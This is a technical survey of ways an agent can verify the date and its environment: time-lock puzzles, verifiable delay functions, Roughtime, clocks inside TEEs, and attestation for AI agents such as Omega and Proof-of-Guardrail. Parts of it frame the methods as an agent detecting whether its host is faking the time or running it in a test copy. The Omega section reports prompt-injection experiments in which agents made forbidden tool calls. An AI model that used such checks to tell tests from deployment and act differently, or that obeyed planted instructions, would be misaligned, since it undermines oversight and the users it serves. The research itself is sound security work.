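The verifier can rule out such a recording by generating a random nonce, submitting it to OpenTimestamps and waiting for a block whose Merkle root covers it. No miner can have found that block before the verifier chose the nonce. To fake the answer, the host would have to mine a new block for this nonce, and more blocks if the verifier waited for confirmations. However, the method takes hours and works only if the host cannot tamper with the nonce or the check. As with a signed token, the verifier also needs its own way to measure the wait.

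Even this check does not stop a relay. A company that tests an agent in a copy of its own network on 4 December can pass the agent's nonce to the real OpenTimestamps servers and return the real proof. If the agent can trust its own calculations and its measurement of the wait, it knows the date to within a few hours, but the database it is using may still be a copy.

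## 2013 to 2019: computations that prove time has passed

A verifier needs to measure how long it waited for an answer, but its host may control the clock. Some computations can replace the clock because a computer can only do their steps one after another. If no machine can do a step in less than 60 nanoseconds, a correct result after a trillion steps shows that the computation took at least 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours.

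### The puzzle of 1996

Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a set time had passed. For example, a bidder in an auction could submit a bid that nobody could open before bidding closed. A key short enough for one computer to find in about a month by trying every possibility would not guarantee a month's delay. A thousand computers could share the search and finish within an hour, and a lucky guesser might find the key on the first day.

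They used repeated squaring instead. The maker of the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number a. The solver squares a, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, squares that, and so on t times:

a → a² → a⁴ → a⁸ → … → a^(2^t) mod n

With n = 77, a = 2 and t = 6, squaring a repeatedly modulo n gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. (The third result is 25 because 16² is 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77.) Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding a second computer doesn't speed up the calculation.

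The maker can take a shortcut because she knows that p = 7 and q = 11. She calculates (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, finds that 2^6 = 64 leaves 4 after division by 60, and gets the answer from 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long, anyone else who wants this shortcut has to factor n, which takes far longer than the squarings. The maker hides the message's key behind the answer and sets

t = T × S

where T is the delay in seconds and S is the number of squarings the solver can do per second.

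Cryptographers call this kind of work sequential. Using more machines doesn't shorten it, but using a faster one does. Rivest and colleagues accepted this limitation because they thought intelligence agencies had many more computers than consumers did, but only slightly faster ones.

The puzzle could also serve as a timer if the maker gave somebody n, a and t and waited for the answer. However, as *Reversible Proofs of Sequential Work* points out, only the maker can check the answer efficiently, because only she knows the factors p and q. An agent on an ordinary server can't keep these secret from its host, which could read them from the agent's memory and answer at once, so the agent needs a check that involves no secrets.

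### Proofs of sequential work

*Publicly Verifiable Proofs of Sequential Work* (Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan, 2011), presented at a conference in 2013, describes a way to check that sequential work has been done. The check uses only hashes, and anyone can carry it out.

Spot checks on a plain chain of hashes would not have proved that time had passed. Suppose a prover claims to have hashed a challenge a billion times in a row, and the verifier checks 100 random links. A cheater could invent 999 values along the chain and have 1,000 computers work on the pieces between them at the same time. Only 999 of the billion links would be bad, so the 100 checks would almost certainly miss them.

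Mahmoody and colleagues replaced the chain with a network in which each point depends on several earlier ones:

1. The verifier sends a challenge.
2. The prover gives each of the N points a label, which is a hash of the challenge and the labels of the earlier points it depends on.
3. The prover puts the labels into a Merkle tree and sends the root.
4. The verifier picks points at random. For each one, the prover reveals its label and the labels it depends on, with their paths to the root.
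5. The verifier recalculates the label.

The connections are dense enough that if somebody deletes any 10% of the points, a path through 90% of N still remains. A cheater who invents fewer than 10% of the labels therefore still has to calculate about 0.9N others in order. One who invents more than that has less than a 90% chance of passing each check, and about a 1 in 38,000 chance of passing 100. (To avoid the second exchange of messages, the prover can choose the points from a hash of the root. The verifier then has to demand more checks, because a cheater can try again with a different root.)

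In *Simple proofs of sequential work*, Cohen and Pietrzak (2018) found a simpler network, a binary tree with some extra connections. They list timestamping among the original reasons for wanting such proofs.

### Verifiable delay functions

A prover can change a few labels in a proof of sequential work and get a different proof that also passes. This is harmless for a timer, but if the result decided a lottery, the prover could keep trying until it found a winning result. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019; first presented in 2018) therefore defined a function that takes a set number of sequential steps to calculate, gives only one acceptable output for each input, and lets anyone check that output quickly.

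Benjamin Wesolowski soon built a verifiable delay function from the repeated squaring used in the 1996 time-lock puzzle. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch describe it in *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation*. The modulus N is again the product of two primes, but this time nobody may know them, not even the verifier.

1. Both sides hash the challenge to get a starting number x.
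2. The prover squares it T times to get y = x^(2^T) mod N.
3. The verifier sends a random prime ℓ.
4. The prover divides 2^T by ℓ, so that 2^T = qℓ + r with r smaller than ℓ, and sends the proof π = x^q mod N.
5. The verifier calculates r for itself and accepts y if π^ℓ · x^r mod N equals y.

The check works because π^ℓ · x^r equals x^(qℓ + r), which is x^(2^T). In the small example with N = 77, x = 2 and T = 6, y is 16. If the verifier sends ℓ = 7, then 64 = 9 × 7 + 1, so q is 9, r is 1, and π is 2^9 mod 77, or 50. The verifier computes 50^7 mod 77, which is 8, and multiplies it by 2^1 to get 16, which equals y.

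In practice, 2^T would have billions of digits, but the verifier needs only its remainder after division by ℓ, which takes about log2 T multiplications to compute, or 36 when T is 69 billion. Computing π takes the prover roughly as many steps as computing y, but the prover can split the work for π among many processors. With 100 processors, the proof adds about 1% to the total time.

To pass off a wrong answer, the prover would have to multiply y by some factor w and then find a number whose ℓth power is w. A prover who knows ℓ in advance can do this easily by picking a number and using its ℓth power as w. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible if the prover learns ℓ only after choosing w and nobody knows the factors of N.

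The prover can also obtain ℓ by hashing x, y, T and N, without waiting for the verifier. It can then try many false answers until one produces a convenient prime. Boneh and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that takes about 2^64 tries if ℓ comes from the first 2^128 primes. They therefore require a 256-bit prime.

The first step hashes the challenge because related numbers have related answers. In the example, somebody who knows that 2 leads to 16 can work out that 2² leads to 16² = 256, which is 25 modulo N, without repeating the six squarings. If y passes the check with proof π, then N − y passes with proof N − π, so both sides have to treat y and N − y as the same answer.

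*Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* (Pietrzak, 2018) proves the same result by repeatedly halving the number of squarings to check. The prover reveals the value v it had after T/2 squarings, which gives the verifier two claims to check: that T/2 squarings turn x into v, and that another T/2 turn v into y. A random number r combines these into the single claim that T/2 squarings turn x^r · v into v^r · y. The prover and verifier repeat this until one squaring is left. For 2^36 squarings and a 2,048-bit N, the proof takes about 9 kilobytes, compared with 256 bytes for Wesolowski's, but the prover can produce it with far less extra work.

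In both schemes, whoever created N could have kept its factors and used them to answer any challenge immediately. Wesolowski suggested avoiding this risk with class groups, mathematical structures that anyone can set up from a public prime and whose size nobody knows how to calculate efficiently.

### From squarings to hours

A number of squarings proves a length of time only if the verifier knows how fast anyone can do them:

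minimum time elapsed = T / S_max

where S_max is the speed of the fastest machine that the prover could have used.

The best-known test of such speeds is LCS35, a puzzle Rivest set in 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings with a 2,048-bit number, and he expected it to take 35 years even as computers improved. In his 2019 talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated two solvers. Bernard Fabrot had used an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years, averaging 720,000 squarings per second. A team led by Simon Peffers had used reprogrammable chips for about two months, averaging 15 million squarings per second.

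Suppose a colleague asks the agent to wait 24 hours before it deletes an old database, and the agent demands a proof that this time has passed. A computer like Fabrot's could do 62.2 billion squarings in a day. How much time they prove depends on what else the host might have used:

| Fastest possible machine | Minimum time that 62.2 billion squarings prove |
|---|---|
| 720,000 squarings per second (Fabrot's computer) | 24 hours |
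| 1.44 million per second | 12 hours |
| 15 million per second (the reprogrammable chips) | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 150 million per second | 7 minutes |

To be sure that 24 hours have passed, even if the prover has a machine as fast as the chips, the agent would have to ask for 1.3 trillion squarings, which would take the desktop computer three weeks. An honest prover therefore needs hardware close to the fastest available. The verifier also has to consider when the prover did the work. If a proof dated 2019 first appears in 2030, somebody may have computed it in 2030 on a much faster machine.

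### Challenges that nobody could have known

These proofs assume that the prover could not have started early. If the agent always began with the number 2, its host could do the squarings once, store the answer and present it at any time. The formal definition of a delay function therefore guarantees the delay only for a random input that the prover did not know beforehand.

A nonce from the verifier meets this condition. If the agent is the verifier, it knows that the squarings began after it chose the nonce. But an outsider who sees the proof later must trust the agent's claim about when it chose the nonce, so a value from a random beacon is a better input for outsiders.

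The US standards institute NIST built a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute, signed and linked by hashes to earlier values. In drand, another beacon, several organisations jointly sign the number of each round, and the signature supplies the random value. Its faster network does this every three seconds. More than half of the members must sign, so a few dishonest ones can't compute future values. Because the rounds follow a fixed schedule, a verifier with the group's public key can tell from the round number when the value appeared. Rivest and colleagues had proposed a similar scheme in 1996, but for unlocking messages. Trusted parties would each publish a signed, previously secret value every hour.

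If a delay function starts from the beacon value published at noon on 4 December and proves that 24 hours have passed, it must now be noon on 5 December or later. A beacon value from that later time would prove the same thing without a day of computing, so the delay function is useful here only to someone who can't get later values or doesn't trust the beacon to have kept them secret until publication.

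Delay functions can also make beacons harder to manipulate. If a lottery takes its numbers from closing stock prices, a trader could simulate last-minute trades and make the one that helps him win. If the lottery first runs the prices through a delay function that takes an hour to compute, the market will close before he can learn which trade would help.

### Timestamps and ledgers

If the input to a delay function includes the hash of a document, the proof shows that the document has existed for at least as long as the computation took. This addresses Haber and Stornetta's objection that a forger can run the honest procedure later with an earlier date, because a forger would need about a year to produce a proof of a year's computation.

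Landerreche, Stevens and Schaffner built a timestamping scheme on this idea in *Non-interactive Cryptographic Timestamping based on Verifiable Delay Functions*. A computer runs Wesolowski's function continuously, which is possible because it can stop after any number of squarings and prove how many it has done. When a new document arrives, the computer stops, puts the output and the document into a block, signs a hash of the block together with the time, and starts again from there. The proof of a document's age consists of all the delay computations since its block.

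In an earlier construction by Mahmoody and colleagues, an attacker with a machine twice as fast could make a document that was really a year old look two years old. Landerreche and colleagues limit this with the signatures and the signed times, which prevent the attacker from reusing honest work. The age claimed in a forged timestamp can be at most

α × min(time since the attacker took over, true age)

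where α is the attacker's advantage in speed. If α is 2 and the attacker took over three days ago, any claimed age of more than six days is true. The scheme doesn't stop anyone from making a document look younger than it is.

They assume that α is no more than 2, but one solution to LCS35 took about 20 times as long as the other, so an operator with an ordinary computer would get a much weaker guarantee. The operator also has to keep the computer running for as long as the documents need to age. That seems hard to justify when OpenTimestamps proofs are free, unless the operator doesn't want to rely on Bitcoin.

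A delay function makes more sense inside a ledger, where thousands of people can share one computation. The design of the Chia ledger motivated Pietrzak's work. Chia's participants set aside disk space instead of computing hashes, and without a delay between blocks, they could use the same disks to rewrite a long history very quickly. The developers of another ledger, Spacemesh, were building a service for a similar purpose, described in their *proof of sequential work*. Landerreche and colleagues suggest adding delay functions to proof-of-stake ledgers. Former Ethereum validators can sign a false history with almost no effort, but with delay functions in the chain, forging a year of history would take them six months on a machine twice as fast as the honest participants' machine. Landerreche and colleagues left network delays and competing branches to later work.

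### Attacks on the functions themselves

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no shortcut. The best evidence Boneh and colleagues cite against one is a proof that speeding up the squaring using only general arithmetic is as hard as factoring N. Designers who tried other functions have had worse results.

MinRoot, from 2021, replaced N with a fixed public prime, partly to make the hardware simpler. Its designers wanted to ensure that no attacker, even one with a huge number of processors, could run it more than twice as fast as their own implementation. According to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, a group of leading cryptographers refuted the assumption behind that goal in three days. They found a way to divide the work of each round among many processors, which also affects two older designs, Sloth++ and VeeDo. The attack needs a great many processors,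 so it doesn't make cheating cheap today, but these functions no longer give a verifier a good reason to trust a particular S_max.

Guan, Riazanov and Yuan (2025) showed in *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* that an ideal hash function alone is not enough to build a verifiable delay function. This result does not affect the schemes of Wesolowski and Pietrzak, because they rely on the algebra of squaring. It also does not affect proofs of sequential work, which can use hashes alone because they don't need a unique output.

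A large quantum computer would break both squaring schemes by calculating the size of the number system and taking the 1996 shortcut. *Papercraft* (Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative based on lattice mathematics, for which nobody knows a comparable quantum attack.

### A host that claims two years have passed

A valid proof sets a minimum on the elapsed time but no maximum. The host can finish the squarings in an hour, keep the answer for a year and then present it. So a delay function can't help an agent that has sent a nonce to a time service and needs to know that the reply came back quickly. The proof also doesn't show where the work took place, because the host can relay the challenge to a rented machine in another country.

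It is much harder for a host to exaggerate how much time has passed. Suppose an agent issued a challenge an hour ago, and its host claims that two years have passed. At 15 million squarings per second, two years would require about 950 trillion squarings. To finish them in an hour, the host would have to complete each one in less than four trillionths of a second, in which light travels about a millimetre. The uncertainty about hardware hardly matters here, because the host would need a machine more than 17,000 times as fast as the chips of 2019.

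An honest host might also fail this test. If two years have passed but nobody began squaring when the agent issued its challenge, no proof exists, and producing one would require another long wait. The agent therefore learns nothing from a missing proof unless somebody had committed to running the computation from the start. A host that can edit the agent's memory could also replace the challenge with one it started working on two years ago.

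## 2016 to 2026: signed answers from live servers

A client that needs the current date can also ask a server with a good clock. Most computers do this with the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which dates from 1985. *NTS* (Obleukhov, 2026) notes that the client sends 48 bytes and gets 48 back, with no signature to check. An attacker on the network can therefore answer in the server's place. If he sets a laptop's clock back a year, the laptop will accept a website certificate that expired during that year, whose private key he may have stolen.

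*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes two other abuses of NTP. Attackers have used NTP servers to flood victims with traffic, because a server's reply can be much longer than the request. They can also forge the "Kiss-o'-Death" packet, an unsigned NTP error message, to make a client stop using a server.

### The circular problem

A signature on the reply would prevent forgery, but the client usually gets the server's public key from a certificate, and it can't check the certificate without knowing the date. Suppose an electronic door lock has spent two years in a warehouse without power, and its clock reads 1 January 1970 when switched on. By that clock, a time server's certificate valid from 1 October 2026 is not valid yet, so the lock rejects the connection that would have given it the date.

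Obleukhov describes two common workarounds and considers both bad. In the first, the lock skips the certificate check until it has the time, which leaves it unprotected when it is most exposed. In the second, certificate authorities backdate their certificates by a few minutes and clients allow some clock error, which helps if a clock is 30 seconds slow but not if it reads 1970.

Shorter certificate lifetimes make the problem worse. Until March 2026, a website's certificate could last 398 days. The limit is now 200 days, and it will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Once every certificate is less than 47 days old, a computer whose clock is two months slow will reject all of them.

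### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS), which the IETF published as RFC 8915 in 2020, adds authentication to NTP in two phases:

1. The client opens a connection with TLS, the protocol that also protects websites, and checks the server's certificate. The two sides derive shared keys, the server sends eight encrypted "cookies", and the connection closes.
2. The client sends ordinary NTP requests, each with a cookie, a unique identifier and a code computed with the shared keys. The server recovers the keys from the cookie, so it doesn't have to remember the client. Its reply repeats the identifier and carries a code of its own.

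A forged reply fails the check, and a replayed one has the wrong identifier. But an attacker can still delay a genuine reply. NTP estimates how far the client's clock is behind the server's from four readings:

offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

The client sends its request at T₁ and gets the reply at T₄ by its own clock. The server receives the request at T₂ and replies at T₃ by its clock. Suppose the clocks agree, each trip takes 10 milliseconds and the server answers at once. The readings are 0, 10, 10 and 20, and the client calculates an offset of zero. If an attacker holds the reply for two seconds, T₄ becomes 2,020 and the offset becomes −1,000, so the client sets its clock back by a second. The error can't exceed half the round trip, but the client has to measure the round trip itself.

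NTS does not solve the circular problem either, because its first phase depends on a certificate. A client also can't use an NTS reply to prove to others that a server was dishonest, because the client holds the same keys as the server and could have made up the reply.

### Roughtime's request and reply

Roughtime, which began at Google in 2016, deals with both weaknesses. An IETF draft by Malhotra, Langley and colleagues (2023), in *Roughtime*, gave its aim as rough synchronisation "even for clients without any idea of what time it is". The client starts with a list of servers and their long-term public keys, so it doesn't need a certificate authority. In Ladd and Dansarie's version, an exchange works as follows:

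1. The client sends a request containing a random 32-byte nonce.
2. The server gathers requests from many clients and makes them the leaves of a Merkle tree.
3. It signs the root of the tree, the time and a "radius", which is the possible error in seconds.
4. It sends each client the signed data, the position of that client's request in the tree and the hashes on its path to the root.

A Roughtime server signs its replies with a temporary key, so the long-term key can stay off the Internet. Each reply includes a certificate, signed with the long-term key, that makes the temporary key valid for a stated period. The client checks that the time in the reply falls within this period. Because this check doesn't use the client's own clock, Roughtime avoids the circular problem of needing the correct time in order to get it.

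The position also gives the order in which to join the hashes. Suppose a request has position 5 in a tree of eight, counting from zero. In binary, 5 is 101. The client reads the digits from right to left and puts the hash from the path first for a 1 and second for a 0:

- h₀ = H(0x00 ‖ request)
- h₁ = H(0x01 ‖ first path hash ‖ h₀)
- h₂ = H(0x01 ‖ h₁ ‖ second path hash)
- h₃ = H(0x01 ‖ third path hash ‖ h₂)

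If h₃ matches the signed root, the server signed after it received this request. The leading bytes, 0x00 and 0x01, keep anyone from passing off a hash inside the tree as a request. The server needs only one signature for the whole batch.

A signed time of 18:30:00 with a radius of 3 seconds is a claim that the server processed the request between 18:29:57 and 18:30:03. Ladd and Dansarie stress that a valid reply proves only that the server made this claim, not that the time is right.

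They also advise servers to send a fraction of replies with a wrong time and an invalid signature. A client that skips the signature check will then sometimes get the wrong time, which gives its developer a chance to notice the mistake.

### Contradictory answers as evidence

To catch a server that signs a false time, the client picks at least three servers at random and queries them one after another. Only its first nonce is purely random. Each later one is

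nonce = H(previous reply ‖ new random value)

The next server therefore signs something that depends on the previous reply, which proves the order of the two. The client goes through the servers twice in the same order. Suppose every radius is 3 seconds and server C's clock is an hour and a half fast:

| Query | Server | Signed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 18:30:00 |
| 2 | B | 18:30:01 |
| 3 | C | 20:00:00 |
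| 4 | A | 18:30:03 |
| 5 | B | 18:30:04 |
| 6 | C | 20:00:03 |

For any two replies, the earliest possible time of the first must not be later than the latest possible time of the second:

time₁ − radius₁ ≤ time₂ + radius₂

The first three replies pass this test, since 90 minutes could have gone by between queries 2 and 3. Queries 3 and 4 fail it, because 19:59:57 is later than 18:30:06. With a single round, the client would have missed the fast clock. (If C's clock had been slow, the first round would have been enough.)

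The client can publish the replies and its random values as a "malfeasance report". Anyone can then recalculate the nonces, confirm the order and see that A or C signed a false time. The contradiction alone doesn't show which one did, though B's replies suggest it was C. A dishonest client can't use this method to frame honest servers, because waiting longer between queries only makes the later reply's timestamp later.

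The evidence is useful only if somebody acts on it, and Ladd and Dansarie leave open who should keep the list of trusted servers and judge the reports. They suggest an online forum of human observers as a simple option. If all the servers are wrong in the same way, their answers don't contradict each other. A thief who steals a temporary key can also keep using it after its approved period ends to sign times that fall within that period, which is another reason for clients to ask several servers.

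### Status, and a rival draft

Roughtime is not yet an Internet standard. The IESG, the committee that approves IETF documents, has accepted Ladd and Dansarie's draft as an Experimental RFC and notes several implementations. IANA (2026), which maintains the Internet's registries of names and numbers, recorded the approval on 27 March. The IETF's *Review request* (2026) lists the draft as waiting for the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication. "Experimental" means the IETF wants to learn how well the system works in practice, including how people maintain the lists of servers.

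*Taistamp* (Mery and Nagy, May 2026) proposed a simpler service, in which the client sends a nonce in an ordinary web request and gets back a signed time. This works on networks that block the ports used by NTP and Roughtime, and an agent that can fetch a web page could use it. The operator publishes its public key in the domain name system (DNS), so it can change the key without updating every client.

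Mery and Nagy accept that this gives up Roughtime's checks between servers, and they offer no protection against an operator who deliberately signs a false time. They recommend protecting the key with DNSSEC, a system of signed DNS records, but those signatures also have start and expiry dates, so a client with no idea of the date can't fully check them. The draft had no official standing and was due to expire on 20 November 2026, six months after its first version.

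### An ordinary web connection

Most clients already get a fresh signature every time they open a secure website. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, a full handshake works like this:

1. The client sends a message containing 32 random bytes and its half of a key exchange.
2. The server sends its own random bytes, its half of the exchange and its certificate.
3. The server signs a hash of all the messages so far, including the client's random bytes.
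4. The client checks the signature with the key in the certificate, and checks the certificate.

The random bytes serve as a nonce, so the signature shows that someone holding the site's private key responded after the client chose them. When a client resumes an earlier session, the server may prove that it knows a shared secret instead of signing again. Unlike an attestation report, the signature does not show what software the server runs. It also does not show whether the database behind the server is real.

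The signed answer also contains no time. A web server usually puts the date in its response, but it protects the response with keys the client also has, so the client can't prove the date to anyone else. The certificate gives a rough date. If a bank's server uses a certificate valid from 1 October to 30 December 2026, today is no earlier than 1 October, assuming the authority doesn't date certificates ahead. The server probably signed before 30 December, since banks try to replace certificates before they expire, but an attacker with an old private key could still answer next year.

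Many companies inspect encrypted traffic with an intercepting proxy, so the client receives the proxy's signature instead of the server's. The administrator installs the proxy's root certificate on every computer. When a client asks for the bank's site, the proxy creates a certificate in the bank's name, answers the client and opens a separate connection to the bank. All four steps succeed, but they prove only that the proxy is live. The proxy can choose any dates for the certificate and alter anything on the page.

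A client can detect an intercepting proxy by comparing the root of the certificate chain with the public authorities' keys, unless its host has replaced those keys too. A private root doesn't show that the client is in a test, because companies also use such proxies on their live networks. Replacing the root certificates would also let a proxy imitate an NTS server, but to imitate Roughtime servers, it would have to change the client's separate list of keys. A relay that forwards the encrypted data without decrypting it leaves the bank's real signature in place.

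### Why the upper limit needs a clock

Suppose a client chooses a nonce at true time s, a server signs the reply at true time p, and the client finishes checking it at true time c. The reply contains a time M with a radius R. If the server is honest, then:

- M − R < p < M + R
- s ≤ p, because the server couldn't sign the nonce before the client chose it
- p ≤ c, because the client has the reply

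The first and last lines show that the present is later than M − R. This limit, like the one from a newspaper headline, requires neither a local clock nor a nonce.

For an upper limit, the client has to allow for the time between the signature and the end of the check. It doesn't know p, but it knows that this interval was no longer than its whole wait, c − s. Therefore

M − R < c < M + R + (c − s)

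The nonce marks the start of the wait, but if the host controls the clock that measures c − s, the upper limit cannot be trusted.

A host can exploit this by pausing a virtual machine:

| Event | True time | Machine's clock |
|---|---|---|
| The machine sends a nonce | 4 December, 18:29:59 | 4 December, 18:29:59 |
| A server signs 18:30:00 with a radius of 3 seconds, and the host pauses the machine | 4 December, 18:30:00 | 4 December, 18:30:00 |
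| The host resumes the machine and delivers the reply | 11 December, 18:30:00 | 4 December, 18:30:00 |
| The machine finishes its check | 11 December, 18:30:01 | 4 December, 18:30:01 |

The machine measures a wait of two seconds and calculates that the time is between 18:29:57 and 18:30:05 on 4 December. The lower limit is correct, but the upper limit is a week too early. With a stopwatch that the host couldn't interfere with, the machine would have measured 604,802 seconds and calculated the correct upper limit of 18:30:05 on 11 December.

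The deception lasts only until the next genuine reply. If the machine sends a new nonce, no honest server will sign a date before 11 December, so the host has to block the request to maintain the deception. The host could also restore the machine from a copy saved just before it generated its nonce. If the copy includes the state of the random number generator, and the generator gets no new input afterwards, the machine will generate the same nonce again. The host can then replay the reply it recorded on 4 December any number of times.

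Even an accurate measurement can be out of date by the time a program acts on it. The host can let an agent confirm that the time is 18:30 and then pause the agent for a week before it sends its next command. The agent can't prevent this, but if the database receiving the command has a reliable clock, it could reject any command that arrives more than, say, a minute after the deadline the command carries.

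A good local clock keeps both limits useful between queries. If the clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction φ, Ladd and Dansarie widen the range by d × φ on each side after d seconds. At NTP's usual tolerance of 15 parts per million, each side widens by about 1.3 seconds a day.

### Clocks inside isolated environments

Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, once had a function for reading trusted time, but it has been deprecated since 2020, according to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025). On newer processors, an enclave can read the processor's tick counter directly, but the host still has some control over it, because the operating system can interrupt the enclave for as long as it likes and change the counter in the meantime.

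*Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) proposes that several enclaves keep time together. Each enclave counts ticks, and a newer processor feature alerts it when it resumes after an interruption. The enclave then treats its own time as suspect and asks the others for the time. If none can answer, it asks a trusted time server.

Bettinger and his co-authors couldn't get the original program, so they wrote their own version and attacked it. An enclave has to calibrate its counter before it can convert ticks into seconds. In their version, the enclave asks the time server to reply to some messages immediately and to others after one second, then compares the number of ticks. The attacker can't read the encrypted messages but can tell the two kinds apart by how long the replies take.

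The test processor made 2,900 million ticks per second. When the attacker delayed the one-second replies by 100 milliseconds, the enclave counted about 3,190 million ticks as one second, and its clock lost 91 milliseconds per second. When the attacker delayed the immediate replies instead, the time difference between the two kinds of reply shrank, and the clock gained 113 milliseconds per second, or about 2.7 hours a day.

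The fast clock also affected enclaves on uncompromised machines. Triad never lets time go backwards, so after an interruption an enclave accepts another enclave's time if it is later than its own. One compromised machine out of three was enough to move the other two clocks forward. The slow clock didn't spread this way, but the attacker could keep it slow by not interrupting the enclave, which then didn't request the time from the others.

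*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) fixed these weaknesses. Enclaves compare their clocks but don't copy each other's time. Each one checks with the others at least every 1.5 seconds or so, even without an interruption, and calibrates over a much longer period. In a test with one malicious machine out of three, the slow-clock attack shifted that machine's time by no more than 130 microseconds. It also made the machine's clock unavailable 40% of the time, which its users might notice. The other machines' clocks stayed available 99.98% of the time.

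This protection assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines and wants the clock to keep working. Both assumptions are reasonable for a marketplace where many people rent out their servers, but not for an agent whose host owns all the machines in the group and doesn't mind stopping them.

T3E, another design, uses the server's TPM as the clock and limits how many times a program can use each reading, so delaying the readings visibly slows the program. But the TPM's owner can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow, an error of almost eight hours a day.

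Isolated virtual machines can measure elapsed time more reliably. According to *TriHaRd*, Intel's TDX detects when the hypervisor has shifted the tick counter and raises an error when the virtual machine resumes. AMD's SEV-SNP has an option that keeps each machine's counter increasing steadily whatever the hypervisor does. If these protections work, a week's pause should appear in the counter as a week, so the machine in the table could have calculated a correct upper limit. Its security would depend on more software than an enclave's does, and researchers are still looking for ways to attack such machines. It would also need a new signed time after every restart, because a restarted counter doesn't record how long the machine was off.

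## 2024 to 2026: attestation applied to AI agents

On 29 October 2024, an AI agent called TEE_HEE began posting on X, formerly Twitter, from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, the agent's makers asked how anyone could prove that an AI is acting without human control after set-up. To address this, they gave the isolated program sole control of an X account and an Ethereum wallet. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*, the program requested an access token for the account, the AI approved the request by logging in through a browser, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

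The proof was meant to convince the account's followers that no human was writing its posts. An attestation report could show which program held the token, but someone also had to read the program and confirm that it never accepted a post from outside or gave the password away. The report was no help with other questions, such as who had issued $TEE, a cryptocurrency that appeared 34 minutes after the makers announced the agent. Phala, a company that works with trusted execution environments, had to explain in *truth of AI Agent* that neither the agent nor its makers had created it.

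*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents of this type "sovereign" because nobody, not even their deployer, can extract their keys, inspect their state or sign in their place. Its example is Spore.fun, also from 2024, where agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs and create successors. The physical attacks of 2025 showed that this claim is too strong if the server's owner is willing to open the case. The owner can also switch the server off without breaking any protection.

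### Omega: a report on every layer

A company that uses an agent in the cloud has to check more than one program. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that summarises employees' financial records. The employer supplies the agent's program and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model to a task. Another company supplies the language model, and a cloud company owns the servers. The employer wants evidence that the agent used the agreed model and adapter, and that the cloud company couldn't read the records.

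The Omega system runs many agents inside one SEV-SNP virtual machine, connected to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) that protects its own memory. The assumed attacker controls the rest of the cloud, including the hypervisor, network, storage and scheduler, and can delay, replay or forge messages. Omega does not defend against physical attacks, side channels (leaks through signals such as timing) or an attacker who stops the service. It also assumes that each component keeps behaving as it did when Omega measured it.

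The measurements build up in layers:

1. The processor measures a small monitor program before the virtual machine starts, and includes the hash in its signed report.
2. The monitor, which contains a software version of a TPM, records the measurements of the firmware and the platform software. Booting continues only if they match the reference values stored in the monitor.
3. The platform software checks the GPU's own attestation report.
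4. When someone first uses an application, Omega measures the agent's code, the model, the adapters and the agent's policy, and keeps the hashes in protected memory.
5. After each request, it measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result.

The user checks the first three layers once. She sends a nonce and receives a report that contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of the public key she uses to set up encryption for her requests. Each later request has its own nonce, and its result comes with what Bodea and colleagues call a differential report, which combines the new hashes with the stored ones.

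Storing hashes cuts the time spent on checks from almost 26 seconds for a first request to about 0.2 seconds for a later one. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, and later requests repeat only the attestation of the input and output.

Excluding those checks, each step of a task took on average 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter form of isolation. Omega also needed 1.54 GiB more memory than the containers. However, it started an agent in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for an agent with its own isolated virtual machine.

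These figures come from a prototype that lacked the measured boot of step 2 and the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from the monitor and the platform. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03% to the running time. They also used an automated tool to prove that the attestation protocol is secure, assuming the hardware reports are secure. The design is convincing in theory, but the experiments did not test the complete chain.

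Omega also checks each tool call against rules that the agent cannot change. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in an agent's context, the agent made a forbidden call in 98% of cases, and the rules stopped every one, sometimes by asking the user to confirm. The researchers had written each rule with the attack in mind, which makes the result less impressive. The planted instructions also still distracted the agent, which made the correct call 99% of the time without them, 71% with them, and 81% with both the instructions and the rules.

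### Proof-of-Guardrail: a report on every reply

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats the cloud company, Amazon, as trusted and the agent's developer as untrusted, whereas Omega's users distrust the cloud company. A developer may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's inputs and replies, and then leave it out or weaken it. Users can't inspect the agent to check because its prompts are a trade secret.

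In their design, a public program f contains the guardrail. Amazon's Nitro system loads f into an isolated environment and measures it, and f then loads the developer's private agent, which nobody measures. When a user sends a message x and f returns a reply r, Amazon's system signs a document containing the measurement of f and

d = H(x, r)

The user checks the signature and the measurement as usual, then recalculates d from the message and the reply. She learns, without seeing the agent's prompts, that this reply passed through this guardrail.

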